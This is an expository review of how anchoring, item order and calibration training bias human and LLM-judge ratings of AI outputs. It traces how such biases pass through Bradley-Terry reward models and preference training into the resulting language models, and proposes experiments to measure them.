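An AI judge could be a cheap second reader, and a developer can blind it to earlier scores by leaving them out of its prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that seeing earlier scores affects a judge's ratings.

Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. Another model had written the texts, which were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, to be competent but not exceptional. One version of the scoring prompt included only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. Another also identified the text as a revision and included the attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, but the prompt presented it as real.

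Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the extra information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest shift in points, 0.71, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The small model Llama 3.2 3B shifted by only a quarter of a point, but this was the largest shift relative to the spread of scores, at 0.71 standard deviations. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. All eight models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

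This effect may not be anchoring in the strict sense. Because every prior score was below the pass mark, the prompt implied that an earlier attempt had failed, and the judge may have responded to that implied failure more than to the number. On one creative text, GPT-4.1 almost always began its score with a 5 when the prompt included no prior score, and with a 4 when it included one. Whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference.

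On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point on the prior score, as a *w* of 0.27 would produce. Kapetanovic and colleagues say separating the two effects would require a prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the prior score. They tested no prior scores above 4, so it is also unclear whether a high prior score would raise ratings.

They used the same summary to test two remedies. With a warning to ignore earlier scores, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the overall drop did not shrink. It was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. These results come from one model and one text.

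The team also tested labels, using 441 human-labelled items from a system that checks marketing messages for prohibited content. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when its prompt left out the old labels, but only 25, or 48% fewer, when its prompt included them. GPT-4.1 therefore behaved much like a human checker who sees a wrong label and leaves it uncorrected.

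Kapetanovic and colleagues found that showing GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68% on the 219 items that an older model had labelled correctly. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. But on the items that the older model had got wrong, even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 23% when it saw the old label and 30% when it didn't. Leaving the old label out is therefore safer than asking the model to ignore it.

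An AI judge that can't see earlier scores could help a developer decide which items need a second human rater. If the judge disagreed with the first rater on 30% of items and only those went to another person, each item would need 1.3 human ratings on average. But models share tendencies, so the judge isn't independent of the model that produced the earlier scores, even though it can't see them. If a rater accepts a wrong suggestion from one model, a similar model may well agree with her, and the item won't reach a second person.

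## Calibration training and drift between items

Raters compare each output with a remembered standard, such as a sense of what a 5 or an 8 looks like. Training sets that standard, and every output they rate afterwards can shift it. Blind rating doesn't prevent this, because raters who can't see other people's scores still remember the last item they rated.

### How one rating affects the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this effect in four sets of labels that crowdworkers had produced for language research. They predicted each score from the same worker's previous score and an expert score for the current item:

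score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × previous score + *b*₂ × expert score + noise

If workers judge each item separately, *b*₁ is zero. A positive *b*₁ means that scores move towards the previous one (what psychologists call assimilation), and a negative *b*₁ means that they move away from it (contrast), as in Beck's example of the hateful tweets.

Two of the datasets had only two possible answers. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events happened first. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, *b*₁ was −0.17 for the sentences and −0.57 for the events. Suppose that a worker who has just answered "no" has an even chance of answering "yes" next. After a "yes", the chance of another "yes" would be about 46% for the sentences and 36% for the events. (Across all workers, Mathur and colleagues describe a small negative effect on both tasks, but their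 table gives +0.198 for the events.)

Either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain these results. A worker who expects about half of the answers to be "yes" may feel that a "no" is due after several "yes" answers in a row. Pairwise choice also has two possible answers, so a rater who has picked the left-hand response four times in a row may start to favour the right-hand one. This is a guess, because Mathur and colleagues did not study preference data.

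The other two datasets used numerical scales. In one, workers rated the emotions in news headlines, and Mathur and colleagues found no clear effect after leaving out those who often disagreed with the experts. That may be because six other ratings came between one rating of an emotion and the next rating of the same emotion.

The translation ratings did show assimilation. Workers scored batches of 100 translations on a 100-point slider that started in the middle. Mathur and colleagues sorted the workers by whether they gave similar scores to repeated translations and lower scores to deliberately damaged ones. The table gives *b*₁ for the whole batch and for each third of it.

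| Workers | Whole batch | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected for poor work | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

For good workers, a previous score 20 points higher would raise the next one by only 0.6 points, but this figure is probably too low. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average from at least 15 good workers instead. Those workers had all seen the batch in the same order, so their average includes any shift they shared.

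A comparison without this control gives a larger effect. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when the previous one scored in the top third than when it scored in the bottom third. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, the averages of those thirds were about 2.2 standard deviations apart, which implies a *b*₁ of about 0.08. That may be too high, because good translations may have happened to follow other good ones in the 12 batches. Either way, the effect is much weaker than that of the phone-digit anchors in Nairobi, where *w* was about 0.49.

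A positive *b*₁ also doesn't prove that the last score acted as an anchor. A worker who is lenient for ten minutes and then strict for ten will give neighbouring items similar scores even if no item influences the next. If the score from ten items ago predicts the current score as well as the last one does, the worker's standard is probably drifting slowly.

Among good and moderate workers, the effect shrank as the batch went on. Mathur and colleagues suggest that these workers were still learning to use the scale at the start. A developer could therefore begin each batch with a few practice items and discard the scores for those items.

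### What a random order fixes

Averaging more workers' scores reduced the order effect in the translation ratings but didn't remove it, because everyone rating a batch had seen the translations in the same order. The gap in scores between translations that followed high-scoring ones and those that followed low-scoring ones was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker's scores and 0.12 with the average of 15. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could lower a translation system's score by always showing its output after a bad translation.

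Their remedy is to show each rater the items in a separate random order. Suppose the previous item typically shifts a score up or down by 2 points. In a shared order, an output that follows an excellent one might gain 2 points from every rater. With separate orders, the shifts differ between raters and partly cancel out. The typical error left in the average of *n* raters is 2/√*n*, or about 1.2 points for three raters and 0.6 for ten.

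Randomising the order therefore turns a bias against particular outputs into noise. If raters make ordinary errors of about 10 points, a further 2 points of noise matters little, since the combined error for one rater is √(10² + 2²), or 10.2. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which tested AI judges of spoken conversations against human raters, randomised the order across raters to keep fatigue from affecting the same recordings for all of them.

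Shuffling a batch doesn't help if the whole batch is unusual. Raters who see only strong outputs for a week may become stricter and give a decent answer a lower score than they would in a weak batch. To avoid this, a developer can mix outputs from different models in every batch. Shuffling also doesn't correct a standard that all the raters learned in the same training session.

### How projects calibrate their raters

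Calibration training is meant to give raters the same standard before they start rating. A full programme has written criteria, scored examples, practice, feedback, a test, and repeat sessions to correct drift.

Recent projects have used different parts of this programme. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which assessed models' feedback on stories, raters worked through a tutorial with examples and then took a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. The team checked agreement and working speed after every batch, and replaced about 360 responses from raters who failed the checks. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 raters of AI-generated science and maths explanations had a calibration session and then scored five practice explanations. Those who disagreed too much with the group received extra feedback. The team took a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.60 as a sign that the raters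 were ready. (This measures agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa.)

The three raters in the voice study scored five practice sessions separately, then met with a moderator to discuss their disagreements. Scoring separately first was sensible because it prevented them from copying each other. But whoever speaks first in the meeting may anchor the others, so revealing everyone's scores at once would be safer. The team recorded its agreed interpretations only informally, which would make it hard to train a fourth rater to the same standard.

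Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues used a more elaborate programme in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a study of whether chatbots' replies about mental health encourage people to depend on the chatbot. Seven graduate trainees in psychology scored a set of replies, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and scored another set. The six the team kept matched the experts' gold scores 78.8% of the time. Writing the manual, calibrating the experts and training the reviewers took a quarter of the 218 hours spent on human evaluation and 38% of its cost.

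Training accounts for only part of the 78.8% match rate. Dropping the seventh reviewer under the project's quality rules may have raised it, and six of the 20 items counted a near miss as a match. The experts who wrote the training material also set the gold scores, so a high match rate could mean that reviewers had learned to judge the replies well or only that they had picked up those experts' habits.

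All four projects trained every rater, so none of them can show what the training achieved. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová et al., 2025) did include a comparison group, although its participants were spotting AI writing rather than rating its quality. The 254 participants, all Czech speakers, saw 17 pairs of short passages, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and were asked which was the person's. One randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they were right, and the other group received no results until the end.

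Immediate feedback significantly improved people's accuracy, although nobody told them what to look for. It also improved their sense of how much they knew. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident, and feedback largely removed this problem.

Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that compared three kinds of brief training for the same task: written advice about useful clues, labelled examples with explanations, and a labelled pair to compare. Only the labelled examples with explanations had a significant effect, which suggests that written criteria alone may have little effect.

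Feedback works well here because each passage has a known author. For a preference rating, raters learn from feedback only how close they came to a score that the developer or an expert chose. If that score is wrong, they will learn the mistake.

### Decades of training for job appraisal

Managers who rate employees have the same problem as people who rate chatbots, because one manager rates as "good" what another rates as "average". Frame-of-reference training tries to give managers a common standard. A trainer explains each quality and describes strong and weak examples of it. Trainees then score a recorded performance, compare their scores, and learn what score experts gave and why.

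*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review had, and found that the training makes ratings more accurate. One of the accuracy measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is roughly the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores across the people being rated.

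Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation, so a rater who gives everyone 5 points too many can still have a perfect correlation with the experts. Training that only moved all the trainees' scores towards the level of the examples would not improve this measure. Trainees must also have become better at telling strong performances from weak ones, at least as the experts judged them.

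Frame-of-reference training seems to work by changing the standard raters hold in memory. Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, compared trained raters with raters given a control training. The trained raters' ideas of good performance were closer to a reference standard, and raters whose ideas were closer rated more accurately.

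These results are encouraging for developers, but rating AI outputs differs from the work studied. Trainees in such studies usually rate a few videos soon after training. A contractor may rate hundreds of outputs on unrelated subjects, and the standard they learned could drift with each one. Job-appraisal research also treats the experts' scores as the right answers, as was done with Badawi's reviewers.

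### Training people to resist anchors

Training can also teach people about anchoring itself. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a half-hour video and an hour-long computer game that both covered anchoring and two other biases. The video explained each bias, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid it, such as considering other starting values. Players of the game also made decisions that revealed their own biases, and received personal feedback and extra practice.

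Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to the game or the video and tested them before training, immediately afterwards and 12 weeks later. Of the 238 people who finished the first session, 192 finished the follow-up.

| Training | Reduction in anchoring straight after | Reduction after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Video | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The effect sizes in the table are not comparable with the 0.825 that Schley and Weingarten found for anchoring, because Morewedge's team seems to have divided the average change by how much the changes varied between people. If the changes followed a bell curve, between 74% and 79% of people showed less anchoring than before.

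The training's effect lasted better than people's ability to recognise the three biases. Among those who watched the video, recognition scores rose from 39 to 74 out of 100, then fell to 52 after 12 weeks. The game and the video reduced anchoring about equally, so the game's personal feedback had no visible advantage for this bias, although it did help with the other two immediately after training.

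The experiment's main weakness is that everyone in it received training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again, even though the team used different versions of the questions. Answers to the anchoring questions were also not very consistent with one another, with a reliability between 0.52 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect. This obscures differences between people more than it distorts the average, so the overall improvement may still be real.

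Shorter training may not be enough. *Come On Down*, a student thesis, found that simply telling people about anchoring had no effect, though its author recommends testing a larger sample before ruling the strategy out. The result is consistent with the poor record of warnings against anchoring.

None of this shows that trained raters would score chatbot answers more accurately. A rater who has learned to distrust anchors may also ignore a suggested score that deserves some weight. A developer who buys such training should test it with both accurate and inaccurate suggested scores.

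### Whether experience protects

Experience may not reduce raters' need for calibration training. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) asked students a quiz question and found that those who said they knew more about the subject were less influenced by an anchor. But Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) found that anchors influenced legal experts' sentencing decisions, and that experience in the relevant field of law did not reduce this influence. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, describe both studies and call the evidence on experience inconclusive.

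The two results may be compatible, because knowing an answer is different from having done a task many times. A student who roughly knows the answer has little reason to rely on the anchor. A judge may have handed down hundreds of sentences without ever learning which ones were right. Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, and Morewedge and colleagues note that forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge.

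If this is right, a programmer who rates code should resist a wrong suggested score better than a novice, because she can find the bug herself. Years of rating jokes or advice without feedback may give little protection against anchoring. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that frequent users of ChatGPT for writing are good at recognising AI-generated text. This suggests that people can learn from experience with model outputs, but it doesn't show that they resist anchors.

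Beblo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 188 people in Mannheim, Germany. Participants stated how much money they would want for ten more minutes of simple office work. The person with the lowest demand in each session got the job and received the second-lowest demand as pay. The instructions illustrated this rule with three made-up demands, which were €0.50, €0.40 and €0.70 for one group and €5, €4 and €7 for the other.

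The average demand was €4.45 after the low example and €8.01 after the high one. Dividing this €3.56 gap by the €4.80 gap between the average example values gives an index of 0.74, but the estimate is very uncertain because the difference in demands was significant only at the 10% level.

Beblo and colleagues conclude that education reduces anchoring, because university graduates' demands differed from the average example value by a mean of €7.46, compared with €2.67 for other participants. However, people who want more money will also end up further from the examples. Suppose that a graduate wants €12 and someone without a degree wants €3, whichever example they see. The graduate is €6.67 from the high example and €11.47 from the low one, while the other person is less than €2.50 from either. Neither is anchored, yet the graduate looks more resistant to anchoring. A better test would measure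 how much demands differ between the high-example and low-example groups, and compare that difference between graduates and everyone else.

Mathur and colleagues studied only crowdworkers, and they leave open whether experts' scores also depend on the previous item.

### When the examples become the anchor

The example in Mannheim was meant only to explain an auction rule, but it probably also changed what people asked for. Calibration training deliberately uses scored examples to change how raters score. A rater who learns that a certain answer is a 7 will judge other answers against it, so calibration may replace raters' different anchors with a shared one.

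Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how many people rate each output. Let *b* be the error that all raters share and *s* the typical size of their individual errors. The typical error in the average of *n* ratings is then

√(*b*² + *s*² ÷ *n*)

Suppose untrained raters have individual errors of 10 points and no shared error. Training reduces the individual errors to 3 points, but the training examples are scored too high, which adds a shared error of 4 points.

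| Raters per output | Typical error without training | Typical error with training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

With these invented figures, training helps when five or fewer people rate each output and does harm when more do. Most projects have only a few raters per output, so even slightly flawed training examples may be worth using. Untrained raters can also share an error, such as a preference for long answers, which good examples could reduce.

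Better agreement after training doesn't show that raters have become more accurate, since a shared anchor would also produce it. A developer can learn more by changing the training examples. School examiners use "anchor papers", sample essays that show what each mark looks like. Osborn Popp and colleagues (2009), in *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment*, had the same writing scored with anchor papers from a single school grade and with anchor papers from three grades.

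For model outputs, two panels of experts could separately choose and score their own training examples. The developer would randomly assign raters to be trained with panel A's examples, panel B's examples, or neither. All raters should get the same amount of practice, so practice alone can't explain a difference between the groups. Afterwards, all the raters and both panels would score the same new outputs without seeing each other's scores. The table shows two results that raters trained with panel A's examples might produce, again with invented figures.

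| Raters | Match with panel A's scores | Match with panel B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60% | 60% |
| Trained by panel A, and learned a better standard | 72% | 70% |
| Trained by panel A, and learned its habits | 74% | 58% |

A developer who checked only against panel A would prefer the raters in the bottom row. Badawi's team could run a version of this test by asking clinicians who did not work on the manual to score some of the same replies.

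The test would miss any bias that both panels share, so the developer should recruit them separately and avoid giving them the same scored examples. To learn what the public likes, the developer should use ordinary users' blind choices as the comparison, because experts may have different tastes.

Repeat sessions need a similar check. Every few weeks, the developer can mix some outputs that raters scored long ago into their work, in a new random order and without the old scores. If the average score for these outputs has risen from 60 to 66, the raters have probably become more lenient. A calibration session that brings the average back to 60 has restored the old standard, but the developer needs independent scores for the same outputs to tell whether 60 was right.

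## What shifted ratings do to the trained model

An anchor damages a reward model most when it changes which of two outputs raters rank higher. A single anchor that pulls every rating in the same direction rarely changes that order, but suggested scores can, because each output has its own.

### From ratings to rewards

Most reward models convert the difference between two outputs' scores into a probability, as Liu, Cai and colleagues did to choose gold items. The formula comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If *r* is an output's score, or reward, then:

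probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In training, the developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

If raters score outputs instead of choosing between them, the developer can pair up the outputs and record the higher-scored one as preferred, or train the reward model to predict the scores. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model treats each comparison as a noisy but unbiased measurement of the difference in quality. Anchored ratings can violate that assumption.

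### One anchor for every output

A scored example in the guidelines might pull all ratings towards the same value, *a*. With an anchoring weight of *w*, an output that would have received *x* receives (1 − *w*)*x* + *wa*. Subtracting the rating of B from the rating of A removes the anchor:

difference in ratings = (1 − *w*)(*x*A − *x*B)

With a *w* of 0.3, a 10-point difference shrinks to 7 points, but A stays ahead.

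A developer who records only which output scored higher gets the same comparisons as without the anchor, and so the same reward model. A developer who trains on the scores gets reward differences that are 30% smaller. This affects the last stage of training, which rewards the language model for high-scoring responses and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the standard formula for the ideal result:

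new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ *λ*)

Here *λ* is the strength of the penalty. Multiplying every reward by 0.7 has the same effect as making the penalty 43% stronger, so the language model changes less than the developer intended. Lowering *λ* corrects this.

Rounding causes a problem that the developer can't correct afterwards. The table shows four outputs that raters score in whole numbers from 1 to 5, with an anchor of 4 and a *w* of 0.3.

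| Output | Opinion without anchor | Score given | Opinion with anchor | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.2 | 2 | 2.74 | 3 |
| Q | 3.0 | 3 | 3.30 | 3 |
| R | 3.8 | 4 | 3.86 | 4 |
| S | 4.6 | 5 | 4.42 | 4 |

Without the anchor, the four outputs get four different scores. With it, P ties with Q and R ties with S, so it is no longer clear from the data which output in each pair is better. An anchor can also separate two outputs that would have tied, but fitting opinions into a narrower range of scores creates more ties than it breaks.

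### A different suggestion for each output

When each output has its own suggested score, the anchors no longer cancel:

difference in ratings = (1 − *w*)(*x*A − *x*B) + *w*(*a*A − *a*B)

The order can now reverse, as in this example with a *w* of 0.3.

| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating without a suggestion | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Suggested score | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| Reported rating | 64 | 64.5 | −0.5 |

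After shrinking, the raters' own opinions add 7 points in A's favor, and the suggestions add 7.5 in B's, so B leads by half a point. If the developer records only the winner, the data will show B as better without showing how small its lead was.

The order reverses when the suggestions favour B by more than (1 − *w*)/*w* times the margin by which raters favour A. That multiple is 9 when *w* is 0.1, about 2.3 when *w* is 0.3, and 1 when *w* is 0.5. Small preferences are therefore the easiest to reverse. If raters prefer A by 2 points and *w* is 0.3, suggestions that favour B by 5 points are enough.

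### Why more raters do not help

Suppose raters' own opinions of A and B vary independently around 70 and 60, with a typical error of 10 points. The table shows how often A gets the higher average rating.

| Raters | No suggestions | Everyone sees 50 for A and 75 for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 48% |
| 3 | 89% | 47% |
| 10 | 99% | 44% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 31% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 6% |

With suggestions on the screen, hiring more people makes the wrong order more certain, because B's half-point lead survives the averaging.

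Extra checks can mislead a developer in the same way. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a quality-control system that treats reviewers' judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when the reviewers share a bias. For example, reviewers might normally approve 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. If a label has an even chance of being right, two approvals raise that chance to 94%. But if reviewers see a suggestion that leads them to approve 80% of wrong labels as well, the chance stays at 50% after two approvals. Paying a third reviewer who sees the same suggestion would be a waste of money, while one who rates without seeing it could help show whether the label is right.

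Statistical correction has the same problem. Ferrara and colleagues consider raters who favour some attribute of a response, such as its length. If every rater's bias towards long responses were 1 unit stronger, and the true reward of long responses were 1 unit lower, the raters would make exactly the same choices. Researchers can therefore use these choices to work out which raters are more biased than others, but not how much bias they all share.

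A suggested score that every rater sees is like one of these attributes because it belongs to the output, so the developer can't separate its effect on the ratings from that of real quality. If different raters see different suggestions for the same output, the developer can estimate the effect by comparing their ratings. A small set of blind ratings would also help, much as Ferrara and colleagues propose using a few judgements from people known to be unbiased.

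### Small shifts can grow in training

A small shift in the ratings can have a large effect on the language model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which 20% of judgements come from raters who have become 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain response. This raises the response's overall chance of winning by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that adds about 0.12 to its reward advantage.

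The last stage of training then multiplies the odds of the response by exp(0.12/*λ*). With a *λ* of 0.1, the odds become 3.3 times as high. If the language model was equally likely to give either of two responses, it now gives the favoured one 77% of the time. A weaker penalty would increase the effect. These figures are illustrative, and a real training run may stop well short of the ideal result.

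Ferrara and colleagues produced an effect of this kind in an experiment with simulated raters. They ended each response with a signature, and the 60 raters tended to favour women's names. Given two equally good responses, a typical rater would have picked the one with the woman's name about 73% of the time. The team then trained language models on these choices by direct preference optimisation. One model signed with a woman's name 50% of the time before this training and 96% of the time afterwards.

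They also used real judgements from 227 people, who tended to prefer longer answers. Training on these judgements lengthened the same model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words). Some of the extra length may have made the answers better.

Their correction adds a term for how much each rater favours an attribute that the developer names. It removed between 81% and 95% of the shift in the signatures and about half of the added length. A method designed for disagreement between groups of raters removed only 4% to 18% of the shift in the signatures, because a bias that all the groups share isn't a disagreement. Their correction doesn't remove biases that the developer hasn't named.

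### From one model to its successor

Suggestions can pass one model's bias to the next through people's ratings. For example, a scoring model might overrate long answers by 20 points, while raters working blind would judge them fairly. With a *w* of 0.3, raters who see the model's suggestions will score long answers 6 points too high. A new scoring model that learns these ratings perfectly will also overrate long answers by 6 points. If that model supplies the suggestions for the next round, the raters' error will fall to 1.8 points.

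The error fades because the raters' own opinions make up 70% of each new rating. It fades much more slowly when people accept most of what they see. With a *w* of 0.7, the error falls from 20 to 14, then to 9.8 and 6.9. That value roughly matches how readily the crowd adopted GPT-4's labels in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

Training might also exaggerate the error a model inherits. If each round of training multiplies the error by *g*, the error changes by a factor of *w* × *g* from one model to the next. It grows when *g* is above about 1.4 if *w* is 0.7, or above about 3.3 if *w* is 0.3. Schroeder and colleagues did not train a successor, so their results support only the first step of this process.

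Ordinary testing on held-out ratings could miss the problem if raters also saw the suggestions on the screen when they made those ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that testing can miss a bias that comes from the raters' own state in the same way.

They also note that the process needs no human raters. GPT-4o wrote some of the training responses for Tülu 3, a family of openly released models, and judged pairs of responses for a later training stage. Tülu 3 could therefore have picked up habits that GPT-4o learned from its own raters. When an AI judge's preferences are used directly in training, *w* is effectively 1.

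### What depends on the simple formula

A single anchor preserves the order of the outputs as long as a better opinion always leads to a higher rating, even if the pull does not follow the formula exactly. But the order can change if the anchor pulls some ratings harder than others, which is likely because uncertain people are easier to move. Suppose that the anchor is 90. Without it, a rater would give 70 to an answer on a subject she knows well and 60 to an answer on an unfamiliar one. Her *w* is 0.1 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second, so she writes 72 and 75, which reverses their order.

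The exact amount of shrinkage, and the point at which two suggestions reverse an order, depend on the formula. The formula probably exaggerates the effect of extreme suggestions, since experiments have found that the pull of anchors levels off as they become less plausible.

The formula also gives the same averages whether all raters move partway toward the suggestions or some copy them and the rest ignore them. In the example with A and B, the average ratings are 64 and 64.5 either way. But if every rater moves 30% of the way, they all score B higher, whereas if 30% of them copy, the other 70% score A higher. A developer who averages the scores would choose B in both cases, while one who counts each rater's preference would choose A in the second. Individual ratings are therefore worth keeping as well as averages.

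### Choosing without scores

A rater who only picks the better of two responses, with no scores on the screen, has no number to drift towards. Other influences remain, such as which response comes first or which one a model recommends. One way to represent them is to add a push, *s*, to the difference in rewards:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B + *s*)))

If A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, unbiased raters prefer A 62% of the time. If raters favor whichever response comes first by the equivalent of 1 unit of reward, they prefer A 82% of the time when A is first and 38% when B is first. Showing each order half the time gives an average of 60%, so raters still prefer A overall, at close to the unbiased rate.

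A message that a model prefers B is harder to correct for because it pushes raters towards B equally wherever B appears, so changing the order doesn't help. Raters choose A only 38% of the time, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Removing displayed scores therefore solves only part of the problem if a recommendation stays on the screen.

### An audit that has yet to find an effect

Two 2026 papers come closest to examining how biased raters affect a trained model. In one of them, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis about rater stress and a way to test it, but they do not show that stressed raters have changed any model.

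One prediction is that raters under prolonged strain will favour replies that comfort the user immediately and at length. Models trained on these raters' choices would then reply this way to people in distress, but not to people with ordinary factual questions. The proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts and measure features such as how early a reply acknowledges the user's feelings and how much of it offers comfort compared with practical help.

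The planned pilot would compare three training stages of one Tülu 3 model to check whether the measurements are reliable and whether they distinguish between kinds of prompt and stages of training. As the paper states, even a clear difference would not show that stress caused it. Showing causation would take data on individual raters or a controlled experiment.

Their calculations also apply to anchors, because they only require that something shifts raters' choices in a consistent direction. The audit is less useful here, because a suggested score can favour any kind of reply, depending on the model that produced it, while stress may favour a recognisable style. An outsider looking for anchoring would need a record of what raters saw.

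### Giving suspect choices less weight

The other paper proposes a remedy. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a number called *β* to the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*β*(*r*A − *r*B)))

When *β* is close to 1, a choice has its normal influence on the reward model. When it is close to 0, the choice has almost none. Developers normally use the same *β* for all choices. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the chance, *D*, that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, then calculate

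*β* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*k*(*θ* − *D*)))

The threshold *θ* sets how likely bias must be before a choice loses influence, and *k* sets how sharply the influence drops. The larger experiment used a *θ* of 0.40 and a *k* of 30, so a choice with a 30% chance of being biased had a *β* of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance had a *β* of 0.05.

They used two existing collections of test questions. The smaller has 205 questions on eight biases, including anchoring, the sunk-cost fallacy and overconfidence. The larger has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. For each question, the team paired a sound answer with a biased one. The team simulated biased raters instead of using human ones, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one.

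| Training on the larger collection | Sound answers chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Simulated choices, all with normal influence | 1.8% |
| Simulated choices, with less weight on suspect ones | 67.6% |

The method clearly worked in this setting, but the setting favours it because a quarter of the simulated choices were sound and the language model only had to identify them. When every rater follows the same suggestion, there may be no sound choices to find. Results also depended on how accurately the language model recognised each bias. The share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training when the model was right more than 85% of the time, but at most 1 point higher when it was right less than 55% of the time.

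The evidence on anchoring is weaker. After training on the small collection, a model chose the sound answer to 44.3% of 100 anchoring questions from the larger one, up from 37.7% without training. Both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing between two options.

In these questions, the anchor is part of the problem and the biased answer shows its influence, but a suggested score on a rater's screen leaves no such trace in the response being rated. The language model might detect the influence if the developer also gave it the suggested scores, but a different model would need to have produced them. Otherwise, it might well classify the raters who followed its suggestions as unbiased.

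### A direct test

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) provides most of the design for a direct test. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a screen for labelling the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech or offensive language. The versions differed in whether the two questions appeared together and which came first, but none showed a suggested label.

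People labelled 51.6% of the tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and between 54.4% and 59.0% when they were on separate screens. Kern and colleagues then trained copies of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each version. They tested the copies on a set that combined all five versions, using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets. For offensive language, the copies trained on single-screen labels averaged 77.2%, and those trained on the other versions averaged 79.2% to 80.2%. Screen design therefore had a small effect on the trained models.

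To study anchoring, a developer could randomly assign raters to four groups and have each group score the same pairs of one long and one short response.

| Group | Score shown beside each response |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| Plain | A model's suggested score |
| Long favoured | The suggested score, with 10 points added for the longer response |
| Short favoured | The suggested score, with 10 points added for the shorter response |

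If *w* is 0.3, the average rating gap between long and short responses should be 6 points larger in the "long favoured" group than in the "short favoured" group. The developer would then train a separate reward model on each group's ratings, using the same starting model, settings and number of ratings for both. Repeating the training, as Kern and colleagues did ten times for each screen, would show how much the results vary by chance. If the "long favoured" reward models give long responses a bigger advantage than the "short favoured" ones, the anchors have affected the reward models. This comparison doesn't require knowing which responses are better.

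To find out whether ordinary suggestions help or harm, the developer needs new prompts and new raters who work blind. The developer can then measure how often the "blind" and "plain" reward models agree with these raters about which of two responses is better. If the two models disagree with each other on 10% of pairs, detecting a 2-point difference in how often they agree with the raters takes about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of success. The blind raters may have biases of their own, such as a taste for long answers, so experts should also judge some of the pairs.

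An AI judge would be a poor substitute for people in this experiment. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of how screen design affects labels, found that showing questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 percentage points but raised the share that language models called offensive by about 3.

Blind rating is usually slower, so a second comparison should give each group the same budget instead of the same number of ratings. With equal budgets, the group that sees suggestions might produce the better reward model even if each of its ratings is slightly worse. The developer should also train a language model with each reward model and have blind raters compare the responses, because a difference too small to notice between two reward models can grow in the last stage of training.
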